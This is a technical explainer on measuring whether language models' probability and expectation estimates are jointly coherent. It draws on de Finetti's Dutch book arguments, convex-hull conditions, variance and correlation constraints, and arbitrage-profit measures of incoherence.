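# Testing whether language models' expectations about related quantities are jointly coherent

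## What it means for a model's estimates to fit together

Large language models can give numerical estimates of uncertain things, such as the chance that a share price falls tomorrow or the population of a neighbourhood. Coherence tests check whether several estimates from the same model fit together. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) gives an example of estimates that do not. A model assigned a probability of 0.4000 to a stock's return landing in a certain range, and 0.3833 to it landing in the adjacent range. The probability for the two ranges combined should equal the sum, 0.7833, but the model gave 0.8167. Andrews and Sarkar chose an unusually bad case for illustration, but none of the three numbers looks odd alone, and the error is visible only when they are compared.

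A random quantity is a number whose value the forecaster is uncertain about. It may lie in the future, like tomorrow's return, or already be settled, like the number of people living in a certain street. A probability is a number from 0 to 1 for how likely an event is, and a probability distribution lists every possible value with its probability. For example, a small ferry might carry 0, 10 or 20 cars on its morning crossing, with probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. The expectation, or mean, is the average of these values weighted by their probabilities: 0.2 × 0 + 0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 20 = 11 cars. The variance measures spread. It is the average squared distance from the mean, using the same weights: 0.2 × 121 + 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 81 = 49. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, here 7 cars.

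A set of stated probabilities or expectations is coherent if at least one probability distribution could produce them all. A forecaster who expects 11 cars in the morning, 9 in the afternoon and 24 over the whole day is incoherent, because no distribution has those three means, however the morning and afternoon counts affect each other. If the forecaster expected 20 over the whole day instead, many distributions would produce the three numbers. A single expectation of 11 cars could hardly fail this test, so testing coherence requires estimates of related quantities.

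### Coherence, accuracy and calibration

Accuracy is how close an estimate is to the true value or outcome. A common measure for probabilities is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, where an outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not, and answering 0.5 to everything scores 0.25.

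A forecaster can be coherent and still very inaccurate. Andrews and Sarkar imagine one who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%. The forecaster's answers are coherent because they all follow from one probability distribution, which puts all its weight on that outcome.

Real models' estimates can fail to add up and still be more accurate than estimates that do. In *Same Place, Different Answer*, Shah, Joshi and Joshi (2026) asked two models for the populations of 30 census tracts in Cook County, Illinois, and, in separate queries, for the populations of the "block groups" that make up each tract. They compared the answers with crude estimates made by multiplying each area's land surface by the county's average population density. These estimates always add up because land areas do, but their median error on the tracts was 62%. The models' median errors were 15.0% and 16.7%,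 even though the sum of their block-group answers typically differed from their own tract answer by about 12%.

A forecaster is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often events happen, so that about 70% of the events it puts at 70% occur. In practice, researchers sort forecasts into bins. For instance, Kim and Kang (2026) use ten bins in *Same Answer, Different Confidence* and average the difference between a model's confidence and the share of its answers that are right. Andrews (2026) points out in *Revealed Rationality* that a model can be well calibrated on many events but still incoherent, or coherent but badly calibrated.

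A calibrated forecaster can still be incoherent, as an invented example shows. Half of all mornings are clear, and rain follows on 20% of them; the other half are cloudy, and rain follows on 80%. A forecaster asked "Will it rain today?" ignores the sky and always answers 0.5. Asked "Will it stay dry today?", the same forecaster checks the sky and answers 0.8 if it is clear and 0.2 if it is cloudy. All these probabilities match the frequencies. But on a clear morning the forecaster gives rain 0.5 and no rain 0.8, which add up to 1.3 even though exactly one of the two will occur. The forecaster used different information for the two questions, and checking calibration does not reveal the inconsistency because it only compares answers with outcomes.

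### Getting a number out of a language model

Elicitation is the procedure for obtaining probabilities or estimates from a model. A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. There are therefore several ways to obtain a number from it.

The simplest way to get a probability from a model is to ask for it and read the written answer. Andrews and Sarkar do this, as do Shah and colleagues. It works with any model, even one whose maker reveals nothing about its internal computation. However, *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cites a finding by Xiong and colleagues that models' written confidence falls mostly between 80% and 100% and mostly on multiples of 5. Such rounding can break a rule of probability even when the underlying estimates don't conflict. For example, if a model rounds the probabilities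 of three equally likely outcomes to 35% each, they add up to 105%. Andrews and Sarkar ask for four decimal places, which makes rounding errors too small to matter.

A researcher with access to the token probabilities can instead take the probability the model assigns to an answer's tokens as its confidence in that answer. But this probability depends on the text before the answer. Kim and Kang kept each answer fixed and changed only the preceding text, across five open models and four sets of questions. The average token score was 0.149 when the answer followed the bare question and 0.732 when it followed the prompt under which the model had originally written it. Token probabilities are also hard to use for answers that run over several tokens. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) estimates that a distribution over 300 airports would take between 300 and 900 runs of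 the model, and most providers show only the few most probable tokens.

The remaining way is to ask the same question many times and count how often each answer appears. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) samples each model ten times per question and bases its confidence on how far the answers agree. But when the airport study repeatedly asked a model to name one destination, the answers were concentrated on so few places that the resulting distribution was useless. The same model spread its probabilities much more widely when asked to write out a whole distribution. The study's explanation is that repeated sampling shows which destination the model would pick, while the written distribution shows how probable it rates each one. If that is right, a mismatch between a sampled figure and a written one is weak evidence of incoherence, so a fair test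 should get all its numbers by the same procedure.

For a quantity such as a population or a price, it also matters which number the model is asked for. Repeated samples yield a mean, a median (the middle value) and a spread, and *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression* (2026) recovers such figures from a model's internal activity, without sampling. The mean of a sum always equals the sum of the means, but this isn't always true of medians. Suppose two independent lottery tickets each pay $10 with probability 0.4 and otherwise nothing. The median payout of either ticket is zero, but the median for the pair is $10, because the chance that at least one pays is 0.64. If a prompt requests only a "best estimate", it is unclear whether the model should give the mean or the median, so a small failure to add up is harder to interpret.

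### Separate and joint queries

In a test with separate queries, the researcher asks each question in its own session, so the model can't see its other answers. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) uses separate queries, as do Andrews and Sarkar, who chose the format because it resembles ordinary use, where different users ask different questions with no shared context. In a joint query, the researcher asks for several linked values in one prompt.

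The difference matters because a model writes its answer from left to right, so each value in a list depends on the values already written. Lei and Cooper (2026), in *Elicitation Matters*, showed models a few points on an unknown curve and asked for its height at other places, either one at a time or all in one list. The curves from the lists were more internally consistent but less faithful to the points the models were shown. Andrews and Sarkar found the same gain in consistency with probabilities. When one of their models received all fourteen events about a stock in a single prompt, its incoherence nearly vanished.

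Agreement within a joint query is therefore modest evidence that a model's answers come from one consistent picture of the situation. A model that has just written 0.40 and 0.38 can add them to get the probability of the combined range, whether or not the two figures had any good basis. Agreement across separate queries is harder to achieve because the model must produce compatible values without seeing its earlier answers. Separate queries are therefore the better test of a consistent picture, while joint queries test whether the model can keep visible numbers consistent with each other.

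Separate queries need to contain the same background information, because a sensible forecaster would give different answers if one prompt contained a fact that another lacked. Andrews and Sarkar's basic test therefore repeats the same sixty past returns and the same instructions in every query about a given stock. Andrews also recommends keeping the model's role the same ("you are a forecaster"), since it is unclear whether answers given in different roles should agree.

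### Why the same question gets different answers

A model may give a different number when asked the same question again. This run-to-run noise has two sources, one of which is deliberate. The software normally picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0, the software always picks the most probable token, which should make the answers identical.

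A model's responses to the same prompt often differ even at temperature 0. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that a model given the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

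The cause is rounding. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order of an addition can change its result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, because the 0.1 is lost when it is added to the huge number, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server processes users' requests in batches, and the batch size, which depends on how busy the server is, affects the order of the additions. Occasionally the small difference in results swaps the two most probable tokens, and the texts differ from that point on. With software that keeps the order fixed, all 1,000 answers were the same. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that fixing the random numbers used for sampling has no effect on this second source of variation. The effect can be large for models that write long chains of reasoning before they answer. In *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism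 in LLM Inference* (2025), one such model's score on a mathematics contest varied with a standard deviation of up to 9% across hardware and batch settings, but hardly varied when the computation kept more digits.

The amount of noise depends heavily on the model and the task. One model in Andrews and Sarkar's study gave the same answer in all five runs for 95% of the questions. Four of the models that Shah and colleagues ran at temperature 0 gave the same population estimate in every run for between 0% and 24% of the areas.

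Noise alone can make a model's estimates violate a coherence rule. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) remark in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* that an election model shouldn't be discarded because it gives a candidate 48% on one run and 50% on the next. Coherence tests are meant to detect persistent incoherence, the part of a violation that remains after the noise from repetition or rewording has been removed. For this reason, Potash words some of his questions three different ways. Averaging across wordings will mostly remove a gap between linked answers if it scatters around zero, but not if it stays on one side of zero.

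### Why people test coherence

The main advantage of testing for coherence is that nobody needs to know the right answer. If a forecaster gives both the Democratic and the Republican candidate a 60% chance of winning the same election, the mistake is visible before the vote. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, proposed checks of this kind for cases where a true answer exists but is hard for people to find, such as the value of a chess position to a program that plays better than any human, or the probability of a future event. Paleka and colleagues built 3,000 checks on questions that resolve in 2028. Andrews and Sarkar ran their test on stock returns two, five and ten years ahead.

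Another weakness of tests on past events is that the model's training data may include the outcomes. This would inflate its accuracy score, but it would not cause false alarms in a coherence test, because a model that had memorised the outcomes would give coherent answers.

Coherence also matters in practice because people combine answers that a model gave at different times. A planner might add up the populations of several districts, or someone weighing a job offer might multiply the chance of a recession by the chance of losing the job if one comes. Potash observes that if the model is incoherent, the result depends on how the person breaks up the question. When linked estimates conflict, at least one must be wrong, though the conflict alone doesn't show which.

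Philosophers and statisticians have long illustrated this problem with a Dutch book, a set of bets at a forecaster's stated odds that loses the forecaster money whatever happens. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, someone gives both a claim and its opposite a probability of 0.51, and so accepts 51 cents as a fair price for a bet on each that pays $1 if it wins. The two bets cost $1.02 together and pay back exactly $1. According to the same entry, Bruno de Finetti called degrees of belief "incoherent" when they are open to a Dutch book. The loss is hypothetical, since a forecaster can decline to bet, and nobody trades against the models in these tests.

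## The rules that linked means, variances and probabilities must obey

De Finetti's betting argument covers expectations as well as probabilities. He defined the expectation of a random quantity as its fair price. *Redesigning quantum theory* (2026), a paper on the foundations of physics, takes from him a version in which a gambler names a price for a quantity X and must then accept any bet with gain c × (X − price). An opponent chooses c, which can be positive or negative. Suppose X is the number of cars on the morning ferry and the gambler names a price of 11. If the opponent chooses c = −2 and 15 cars turn up, the gambler loses 8. Because the opponent chooses the sign of c, the gambler has no reason to name a price that is too high or too low.

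A bookmaker who must take any bet, in either direction, at the same prices has to set prices that obey the theorems of probability, whatever their attitude to risk. Otherwise a clever opponent will win for sure. De Finetti made this argument in 1931, in a reply translated in *The birth of (a robust) Arbitrage Theory in de Finetti's early contributions* (Maggis, 2023). He was answering the objection that such prices reveal a taste for risk as much as an opinion, which he conceded for a single bet.

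### De Finetti's condition

Suppose a shop sells between 0 and 5 umbrellas on a dry day and between 20 and 30 on a wet one. Each possible day can be plotted as a point, with rain (1 for rain, 0 for none) on one axis and sales on the other. The points form two lines, one for dry days and one for wet days. For any probability distribution over the possible days, the probability of rain and the expected sales are weighted averages over these points. The set of all such averages is the convex hull of the points, the region inside a rubber band stretched around them. When the probability of rain is 0.5, this region runs from 10 umbrellas (half of 0 plus half of 20) to 17.5 (half of 5 plus half of 30). A forecaster who gives rain a probability of 0.5 and expects to sell 20 umbrellas is therefore incoherent, although each number is reasonable alone.

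De Finetti showed that stated values are coherent exactly when, taken together as a point, they lie in the closed convex hull (the hull including its boundary) of the combinations of values that the quantities can take together. This holds for any number of quantities, as long as each has a fixed lower and upper limit. For quantities with finitely many values, Gilio and Sanfilippo (2013), in *Conditional random quantities and compounds of conditionals*, write the condition as a system of equations. A solution gives every possible case a weight of at least zero, so that the weights add up to 1 and the weighted average of each quantity equals its stated value. These weights form a probability distribution that could have produced the stated values.

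To prove one half, suppose the stated values are averages under some distribution. Then every combination of bets at those prices has an average gain of zero under it, so no combination can lose in every case. For the other half, suppose the point lies outside the hull. A straight line (or, with more quantities, a flat surface) then separates the point from the hull, and the opponent can use its slope to choose bets. In the umbrella example, sales never exceed 5 + 25 × rain, but the forecaster's 20 is more than 5 + 25 × 0.5 = 17.5. So the opponent sells the day's umbrella count at the forecaster's price of 20 and buys 25 bets on rain at 0.5 each. The opponent then gains at least 2.5 whether or not it rains.

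Maggis proves that stated values are coherent exactly when they satisfy every linear inequality that the quantities themselves satisfy in all possible cases. We can therefore derive a rule by taking a linear relation that always holds and replacing each quantity with its stated expectation. The measures of incoherence are based on the same condition. For example, Andrews and Sarkar's arbitrage profit, the largest gain a bettor can guarantee, is zero exactly when the stated probabilities lie in the hull.

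The words "closed" and "bounded" matter only in unusual cases. Maggis considers a quantity that can take any value above 0 and up to 1, with a stated expectation of 0. An opponent who buys it at that price always gains something but can't guarantee any fixed amount, so the price counts as coherent even though no ordinary probability distribution has that mean. The rules become much weaker when the quantity has no upper limit. *Infinite Previsions and Finitely Additive Expectations* (2013) describes a quantity that equals 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, 3 with probability 1/8 and so on. Its usual mean is 2, but any expectation from 2 to infinity is coherent. An opponent who sells the quantity at too high a price can protect against only finitely many of its values, and the rest have no upper limit. Neither problem arises for the population of a town, which is a whole number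 with an obvious maximum.

De Finetti gave a second definition of coherence, which does not involve betting. *Dominating countably many forecasts* (2014) explains that forecasts are coherent in this sense if no rival set of forecasts is sure to have a lower total squared error. Under both definitions, the expectation is the right forecast.

### Totals and events

The simplest relation is that a total always equals the sum of its parts, so the expected total must equal the sum of the expected parts. The forecaster from the previous section who expected 11 cars in the morning, 9 in the afternoon and 24 over the day breaks this rule. An opponent can buy bets on the two parts for 20, sell a bet on the day for 24 and keep 4 whatever happens, because the payouts cancel. This works even if a busy morning always means an empty afternoon. By the same reasoning, doubling a quantity doubles its expectation,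 and a quantity that never exceeds another can't have a higher expectation.

Probabilities obey the same rules as expectations, because an event's probability is the expectation of a quantity worth 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. For an event and its opposite, the only possible points are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and their hull is the line between them, where the two values add up to 1. For a longer list of events, each possible outcome gives a string of zeros and ones, and the coherent probabilities fill the solid shape with those strings as corners. Hess and Levine (2024) give weather examples in *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs*. The probabilities of "warm and rainy" and "cold and rainy" must add up to the probability of "rainy", because every rainy day is one or the other.

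They also give the rule for "or". Adding the probabilities of warm weather and rain counts warm, rainy days twice, so

P(warm or rainy) = P(warm) + P(rainy) − P(warm and rainy).

The addition rule constrains even a forecaster who never states a probability for "or", because that probability can't exceed 1. If warm weather has a probability of 0.7 and rain 0.6, the probability of both together must be at least 0.3. It can be at most 0.6, since every warm, rainy day is a rainy day. The probability of "warm or rainy" must therefore lie between 0.7 and 1. *The fundamental theorem of prevision* covers the general problem, for events and for quantities of any kind. Given some stated values, it finds the lowest and highest coherent values for a further quantity by linear programming, a standard method for finding the extremes of a linear expression under linear constraints.

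A set of answers can pass every check on pairs of events and still be incoherent. Suppose a forecaster gives each of three candidates a 0.5 chance of winning an election and says that no two of them can both win. The probabilities for any two candidates add up to 1, which is coherent if the third has no chance. But all three add up to 1.5, and the total can't exceed 1. Andrews therefore prefers a test based on de Finetti's full condition to a list of selected checks, because answers that pass the full test can't fail any other coherence test applied to them.

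A conditional probability can be treated as the fair price of a bet that is called off if the condition fails. Suppose someone sets a price of p for a bet that they will lose their job if there is a recession. In Gilio and Sanfilippo's account of such bets, the buyer pays p and receives 1 if there is a recession and the job is lost, nothing if there is a recession and the job is kept, and a refund of p if there is no recession. The buyer's net gain is (job loss − p) × recession, where each event equals 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. At a fair price the expected gain is zero, so P(job loss and recession) = p × P(recession).

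The law of total probability follows, because a job is lost either in a recession or outside one:

P(job loss) = P(recession) × P(job loss if recession) + P(no recession) × P(job loss if no recession).

If the chance of a recession is 0.2, and the chance of losing the job is 0.3 in a recession and 0.05 otherwise, the overall chance of losing it must be 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.10. The same rule applies to any list of conditions of which exactly one must hold. The overall chance is a weighted average of the chances under each condition, so it can't exceed the largest of them. We can therefore tell that an overall chance of 0.35 is incoherent here without knowing how likely a recession is.

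The law of total expectation is the same rule for quantities. If the ferry carries an average of 16 cars on sunny mornings and 6 on rainy ones, and half of all mornings are sunny and the rest are rainy, the expected number across all mornings must be 11. When a condition has probability zero, these two laws do not restrict the answers given under it. Gilio and Sanfilippo's definition still requires those answers to be coherent among themselves, so the chances of losing and keeping the job in an impossible recession must add up to 1.

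### Variances and correlations

The rules for spread start from the fact that a square is never negative. If m is the stated mean of X, then (X − m)² ≥ 0, so X² is always at least 2mX − m². This inequality is linear in X² and X, so it must also hold for their expectations. Writing E[ ] for "the expectation of", this gives E[X²] ≥ 2m × m − m² = m², or E[X²] ≥ E[X]². The difference between the two sides is the variance. For the ferry that carries 0, 10 or 20 cars with probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, the expected square is 170 and the squared mean is 121, so the variance is 49, as found earlier.

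Asking a model directly for a variance or standard deviation hardly tests the rule that neither can be negative, because the text it was trained on gives positive numbers for them and it will almost never write a negative one. The test is useful only when several answers together imply a variance or covariance that none of them states. For example, if a model gives 11 for the expected number of cars and 115 for the expected square of that number, the implied variance is 115 − 11² = −6.

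Known limits on a quantity also cap its variance. If the ferry holds at most 20 cars and X is the number aboard, then X × (20 − X) is never negative. Taking expectations shows that the variance can't exceed m × (20 − m), where m is the mean. For a mean of 11 the cap is 99, so a stated standard deviation of 12 would be too large, because its square is 144.

The spread of a total depends on how its parts move together. The covariance of two quantities is the expected product of their distances from their means, so it is positive if they tend to be high at the same time. The variance of a total is

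Var(X + Y) = Var(X) + Var(Y) + 2 × Cov(X, Y).

Dividing the covariance by both standard deviations gives the correlation, which must lie between −1 and 1 because a variance can't be negative. If each quantity is divided by its own standard deviation, so that both have a variance of 1, the variance of their sum is 2 + 2 × correlation and the variance of their difference is 2 − 2 × correlation.

Suppose a model gives standard deviations of 10 and 4 for two parts and 5 for their total. The variances are 100, 16 and 25, so twice the covariance of the parts must be 25 − (100 + 16) = −91. The covariance is therefore −45.5, and the correlation is −45.5 / (10 × 4), or about −1.14, which is impossible because a correlation cannot be below −1. For these two parts, the standard deviation of the total must be between 6, when their correlation is −1, and 14, when it is 1.

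This range is wide, so the test misses many poor answers. A model passes if it adds the standard deviations and answers 14, although that answer implies a correlation of exactly 1. If the parts were independent, the right answer would be about 10.8. With more parts, the lower limit is often zero. Three parts with standard deviations of 10 each can have a total with any standard deviation from 0 to 30. The gap between the summed standard deviations and the standard deviation of the sum can be zero but never negative. Hu and Kang (2026), in *Coherence is not enough*, call this gap the diversification benefit, after the way investors reduce risk by spreading their money.

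The law of total variance gives a tighter limit when a forecast depends on which of several situations arises. The overall variance equals the average variance within the situations plus the variance of their means. Suppose two states of the economy are equally likely and a firm's expected profit is 0 in one and 20 in the other. The overall mean is 10, and each state's mean is 10 away from it, so the variance of the means is 100. The overall standard deviation therefore can't be below 10, even if the profit is certain once the state is known. A stated value of 8 would imply an average variance within the states of 64 − 100 = −36. If the standard deviations within the states are 6 and 8, the overall variance must be 100 + (36 + 64) / 2 = 150, so the overall standard deviation is about 12.2. A forecaster can easily break this rule by giving the standard deviation within a typical state as the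 overall standard deviation.

With three or more quantities, correlations that look possible in pairs may be impossible together. Suppose a model says that the share price of company A has a correlation of 0.9 with that of B and 0.9 with that of C, while B and C have a correlation of only 0.3. Rescale each price so that its variance is 1, and consider the combination B + C − 1.8 × A. Its variance is

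1 + 1 + 3.24 + 2 × 0.3 − 2 × 1.8 × 0.9 − 2 × 1.8 × 0.9 = −0.64,

which is impossible. If r stands for the correlation of B and C, the same calculation gives 2r − 1.24, so r must be at least 0.62. Geometry offers another way to see this. A correlation corresponds to the cosine of an angle between two arrows. A correlation of 0.9 is an angle of about 26 degrees, so B and C are at most 52 degrees apart, and the cosine of that angle is 0.62.

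No weighted sum of the quantities may have a negative variance. A table of variances and covariances that meets this rule is positive semidefinite. If the quantities have no upper or lower limits, this is the only restriction on their variances and covariances, because a multivariate normal distribution exists for any means and any such table.

The rule becomes much stricter as the number of quantities grows. *Correlation Matrices in High Dimensions* (Hansen, 2026) gives a formula for the share of all conceivable sets of correlations that are possible. The share is about six in ten for three quantities, but about 2 in 100 trillion for ten, which have 45 correlations between them. Forecasters don't choose correlations at random, though, and ten quantities can have any correlations between −1/9 and 1/9. But Hansen also shows that when there are many quantities, a typical possible set is close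 to being impossible. Small errors in a model's stated correlations could therefore make them impossible, even if the underlying judgments were sound.

### When a mismatch is not incoherence

A mismatch between answers counts as incoherence only if the rule applies to the numbers the model gave. The additivity rule applies to means, but a model may give medians, which need not add, as in the lottery ticket example in the previous section. Suppose a traveller has two independent waits, each exponentially distributed with a mean of one hour, so that short waits are common and long ones rare. The chance that one wait lasts longer than t hours is e^(−t), which equals one half at 0.69 hours. The chance that both together last longer than t hours is (1 + t) × e^(−t), which equals one half at 1.68 hours. The medians of the two waits add up to 1.39 hours, about 17% less than the median of the total.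 A forecaster who gave all three medians exactly would seem to fail the test, even though the answers come from a single distribution.

The median of a sum equals the sum of the medians when the quantities are jointly normal, because each median then equals the mean. Other percentiles generally don't add this way, even for normal distributions. Hu and Kang show that, for continuous quantities, the percentiles add at every level only if the quantities always rise and fall together. They measured the difference with forecasts of domestic tourism in 76 Australian regions. The sum of the regional 95th percentiles typically differed from the 95th percentile of the forecast national total by about 1.6 times the width of the national forecast's 90% range. A planner who asked a model for pessimistic regional and national figures could see a similar gap even if the model made no error.

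The means of linked quantities must satisfy the equation that links the quantities only if that equation is linear. In Hu and Kang's example, two scenarios are equally likely: 10 unemployed people in a labour force of 100, or 40 in a labour force of 200. The unemployment rates are 10% and 20%, so the mean rate is 15%, but the mean number of unemployed people divided by the mean labour force is 25/150, or about 16.7%. Both figures are correct. They differ because the expected number of unemployed people equals the expected rate times the expected labour force, plus the covariance of the rate and the labour force, which is positive here. For the same reason, a test of whether parts sum to a total needs counts. Shah and colleagues apply the additivity rule to populations but not to median incomes, because an area's median income is not the sum of its parts' medians.

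Asking for the probability-weighted average can avoid some of this ambiguity. Stating how the answer will be scored can also help, because the mean minimises expected squared error while the median minimises expected absolute error.

The answers must also rest on the same information. If two shops are each equally likely to have sold 10 or 30 umbrellas, a perfect Bayesian, who updates on evidence exactly as probability theory requires, expects 20 from each shop and 40 in total. But if the prompt about the first shop includes a receipt showing that it sold 30, and the prompts about the second shop and the total do not, the answers will be 30, 20 and 40. The parts then exceed the total by 10, even though each answer is the best possible one given its prompt.

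A receipt showing 10 would have been just as likely and would have produced a gap of −10. A perfect Bayesian's gaps should average about zero across many such cases, if facts turn up as often as the Bayesian expects. A persistent gap in one direction is therefore harder to explain by differences in information. This reasoning applies to the full set of cases, but may fail for a subset that the researcher selects using facts the forecaster didn't have.

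This qualification matters for the census study by Shah and colleagues, where each prompt described only one area. A forecaster that is unsure about an area can sensibly pull its estimate toward a typical size, but separate estimates made this way need not add up. Simple statistical regressions given the same descriptions also produced estimates that did not add up to their own totals. The study's mismatches are real, but some could come from a forecaster that used each prompt well. Potash avoids the problem by putting the same records in every query about an item.

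It can be hard to decide what counts as information. Language models learn by predicting text, and the style of a text may be evidence about what its author believes. Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, imagines a training text written half by an author who asserts a claim and half by one who denies it. Each has a preferred style but sometimes uses the other's. Suppose the author who asserts the claim wrote 70% of the text in the first style and 30% of the text in the second. A model that has learned the text perfectly will then give the claim a probability of 0.7 when asked in the first style and 0.3 when asked in the second. A bettor could buy a bet on the claim at 0.3, sell it at 0.7 and gain 0.4 whether or not the claim is true.

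Style was evidence about the author, and Dragonevskiy accepts that the model has made no error in Bayesian reasoning. But a user's writing style provides no evidence about the claim, so for someone relying on the answers the two probabilities should be equal. On this view, different answers to reworded questions count as incoherence only if the rewording was meant to preserve the meaning.

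## Measuring how far a set of answers breaks the rules

De Finetti's condition only separates coherent answers from incoherent ones, so a slightly inconsistent forecaster fails it just as a wildly inconsistent one does. The amount of money a bettor could win for certain can't by itself grade the failures, because a bettor who is sure of winning one cent can multiply every stake by a thousand and be sure of ten dollars. For this reason, *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) uses Dutch books only as a yes-or-no test. A graded measure needs a limit on the bettor, and the choice of limit affects which errors look serious.

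### A cap on the total stake

Andrews and Sarkar limit the total amount staked, an approach that Andrews had proposed for language models. They start by listing the finest outcomes that the questions distinguish. In their stock example these are four ranges for the next day's return, measured in standard deviations of the stock's recent returns. A table then records which outcomes belong to which event, with 1 for "belongs" and 0 for "does not". For the three events behind the mismatch described at the start of the report, the table is:

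| Event | Below −1 | −1 to 0 | 0 to 1 | 1 or more | Stated probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return between −1 and 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.4000 |
| Return between 0 and 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.3833 |
| Return between −1 and 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.8167 |

Write p_i for the stated probability of event i and M_ij for the table's entry for event i and outcome j. A stake of b_i on event i costs b_i × p_i and pays b_i if the event happens. A negative stake is a bet against the event. If outcome j occurs, the bettor's profit is

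Σ_i b_i × (M_ij − p_i).

The arbitrage profit is the largest amount t that the bettor can guarantee in every outcome when the sizes of all the stakes add up to at most 1. Linear programming can find it by treating t and the stakes as variables and maximizing t.

In the example, the bettor buys a third of a unit of each narrow range and sells a third of a unit of the wide one. If the return lands in either narrow range, the bettor collects 1/3 on one bet and owes 1/3 on the bet sold. If it lands elsewhere, no bet pays. The payouts cancel in every case, so the bettor keeps the difference in prices:

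(0.8167 − 0.4000 − 0.3833) / 3 = 0.0111.

Andrews and Sarkar asked about fourteen events for this stock, and no bets on the other eleven would improve on this profit.

The program runs quickly when the list of outcomes is short, but the list can grow fast. Twenty yes-or-no events with no logical connection between them have more than a million possible combinations.

### Why the profit equals a distance

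The arbitrage profit also equals the size of the smallest adjustment that would make the stated probabilities coherent, where an adjustment's size is the largest change it makes to any one probability. In the stock example, raising each of the two narrow probabilities by 0.0111 and lowering the wide one by 0.0111 makes the narrow ones sum to the wide one, and no smaller adjustment would work.

One half of the proof shows that, for any coherent probabilities q_i, no bettor can guarantee a profit above the largest gap between q_i and p_i. Coherent probabilities come from some distribution over the outcomes. Under that distribution, the bettor's average profit is Σ_i b_i × (q_i − p_i). Each term is at most the size of the stake times the largest gap, and the stake sizes add up to at most 1, so the average profit can't exceed the largest gap. The guaranteed profit is the profit in the worst outcome,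 which can't exceed the average.

The other half shows that the bettor can actually earn this much. Imagine a game in which the bettor chooses stakes, an opponent chooses a distribution over the outcomes, and the bettor receives the average profit. Letting the opponent choose a distribution instead of a single outcome makes no difference, because an average is never lower than its lowest term. The average profit is linear in the stakes and linear in the distribution, and both players choose from closed, bounded and convex sets. Under these conditions the minimax theorem guarantees that the order of moves does not matter:

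max over b of min over q of Σ_i b_i × (q_i − p_i) = min over q of max over b of Σ_i b_i × (q_i − p_i).

On the right-hand side, the opponent moves first by choosing q. The bettor then sees q and puts the whole stake on the event with the largest gap between q and p, buying if q is above p and selling if it is below. This earns that gap, so the opponent's best choice is the coherent set whose largest gap is smallest.

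This result means that if the arbitrage profit is 0.05, at least one answer must change by five percentage points or more to make the set coherent. Four decimal places are enough to rule out rounding as a cause, because rounding moves a coherent answer by at most 0.00005 and, by the same result, can't create a larger profit than that. With two decimal places the limit would be 0.005, almost half the profit in the stock example.

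Averaging repeated answers can't raise the score either. Suppose a model gives an event and its opposite probabilities of 0.52 and 0.50 on one run, and 0.48 and 0.50 on the next. The profit is 0.01 on each run, but the averaged answers are 0.50 and 0.50, which leave no profit.

### Other limits on the bettor

A cap on the total stake lets the bettor put everything on the worst mistake. Kato (2026), in *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence*, caps each stake separately. The guaranteed profit then equals the smallest possible weighted average of the gaps between the stated answers and coherent ones, a result Kato credits to De Bona and Finger. Suppose a model answers two unrelated pairs of questions, each about an event and its opposite, and one pair of answers adds up to 1.1 and the other to 1. With equal weights, Kato's measure is 0.025, and it rises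 to 0.05 if the second pair also adds up to 1.1. Andrews and Sarkar's measure is 0.05 in both cases.

Another option is to limit the bets by what the forecaster can afford to lose. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues, 2026) does this for forecasts that change as data arrive. It compares a model's current forecast with the average forecast the model expects to make after seeing the new data. If D is the largest gap between the two in any event's probability, a bettor can be certain of winning at most D / (1 + D) of the forecaster's wealth. A model that now gives rain a probability of 0.5, but expects to give it 0.6 on average after receiving data on the sky, could lose 0.1 / 1.1, or about 9%, of its wealth.

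### Betting against a market maker

Paleka and colleagues treat the model's probabilities as the opening prices of a logarithmic market maker, a program that always offers to trade and moves its price against the trader after each trade. They place no cap on the stakes. A trader who moves an event's price from p to r gains log(r / p) if the event happens and log((1 − r) / (1 − p)) if it doesn't, using natural logarithms. For example, moving a price from 0.5 to 0.6 gains 0.18 if the event happens and loses 0.22 otherwise. The score is the largest total profit that a trader can guarantee across all the questions in a check by moving the prices.

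Suppose the model gives an event a probability of p and its opposite q. The trader moves the first price to r and the second to 1 − r. The total profit is

- log(r / p) + log(r / (1 − q)) if the event happens,
- log((1 − r) / (1 − p)) + log((1 − r) / q) if it doesn't.

Raising r increases the first figure and reduces the second, so the guaranteed profit is largest where they are equal. Solving for r and substituting it back gives

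profit = −2 × log( √(p × (1 − q)) + √((1 − p) × q) ).

For p = 0.5 and q = 0.6, the square roots are 0.4472 and 0.5477. They add up to 0.9949, whose logarithm is −0.0051, so the profit is about 0.01. The trader earns it by moving the prices to about 0.45 and 0.55. If the answers are 0.5 and 0.51, the excess over 1 is ten times smaller and the profit falls by a factor of a hundred, to about 0.0001, because for small errors the profit grows with the square of the excess.

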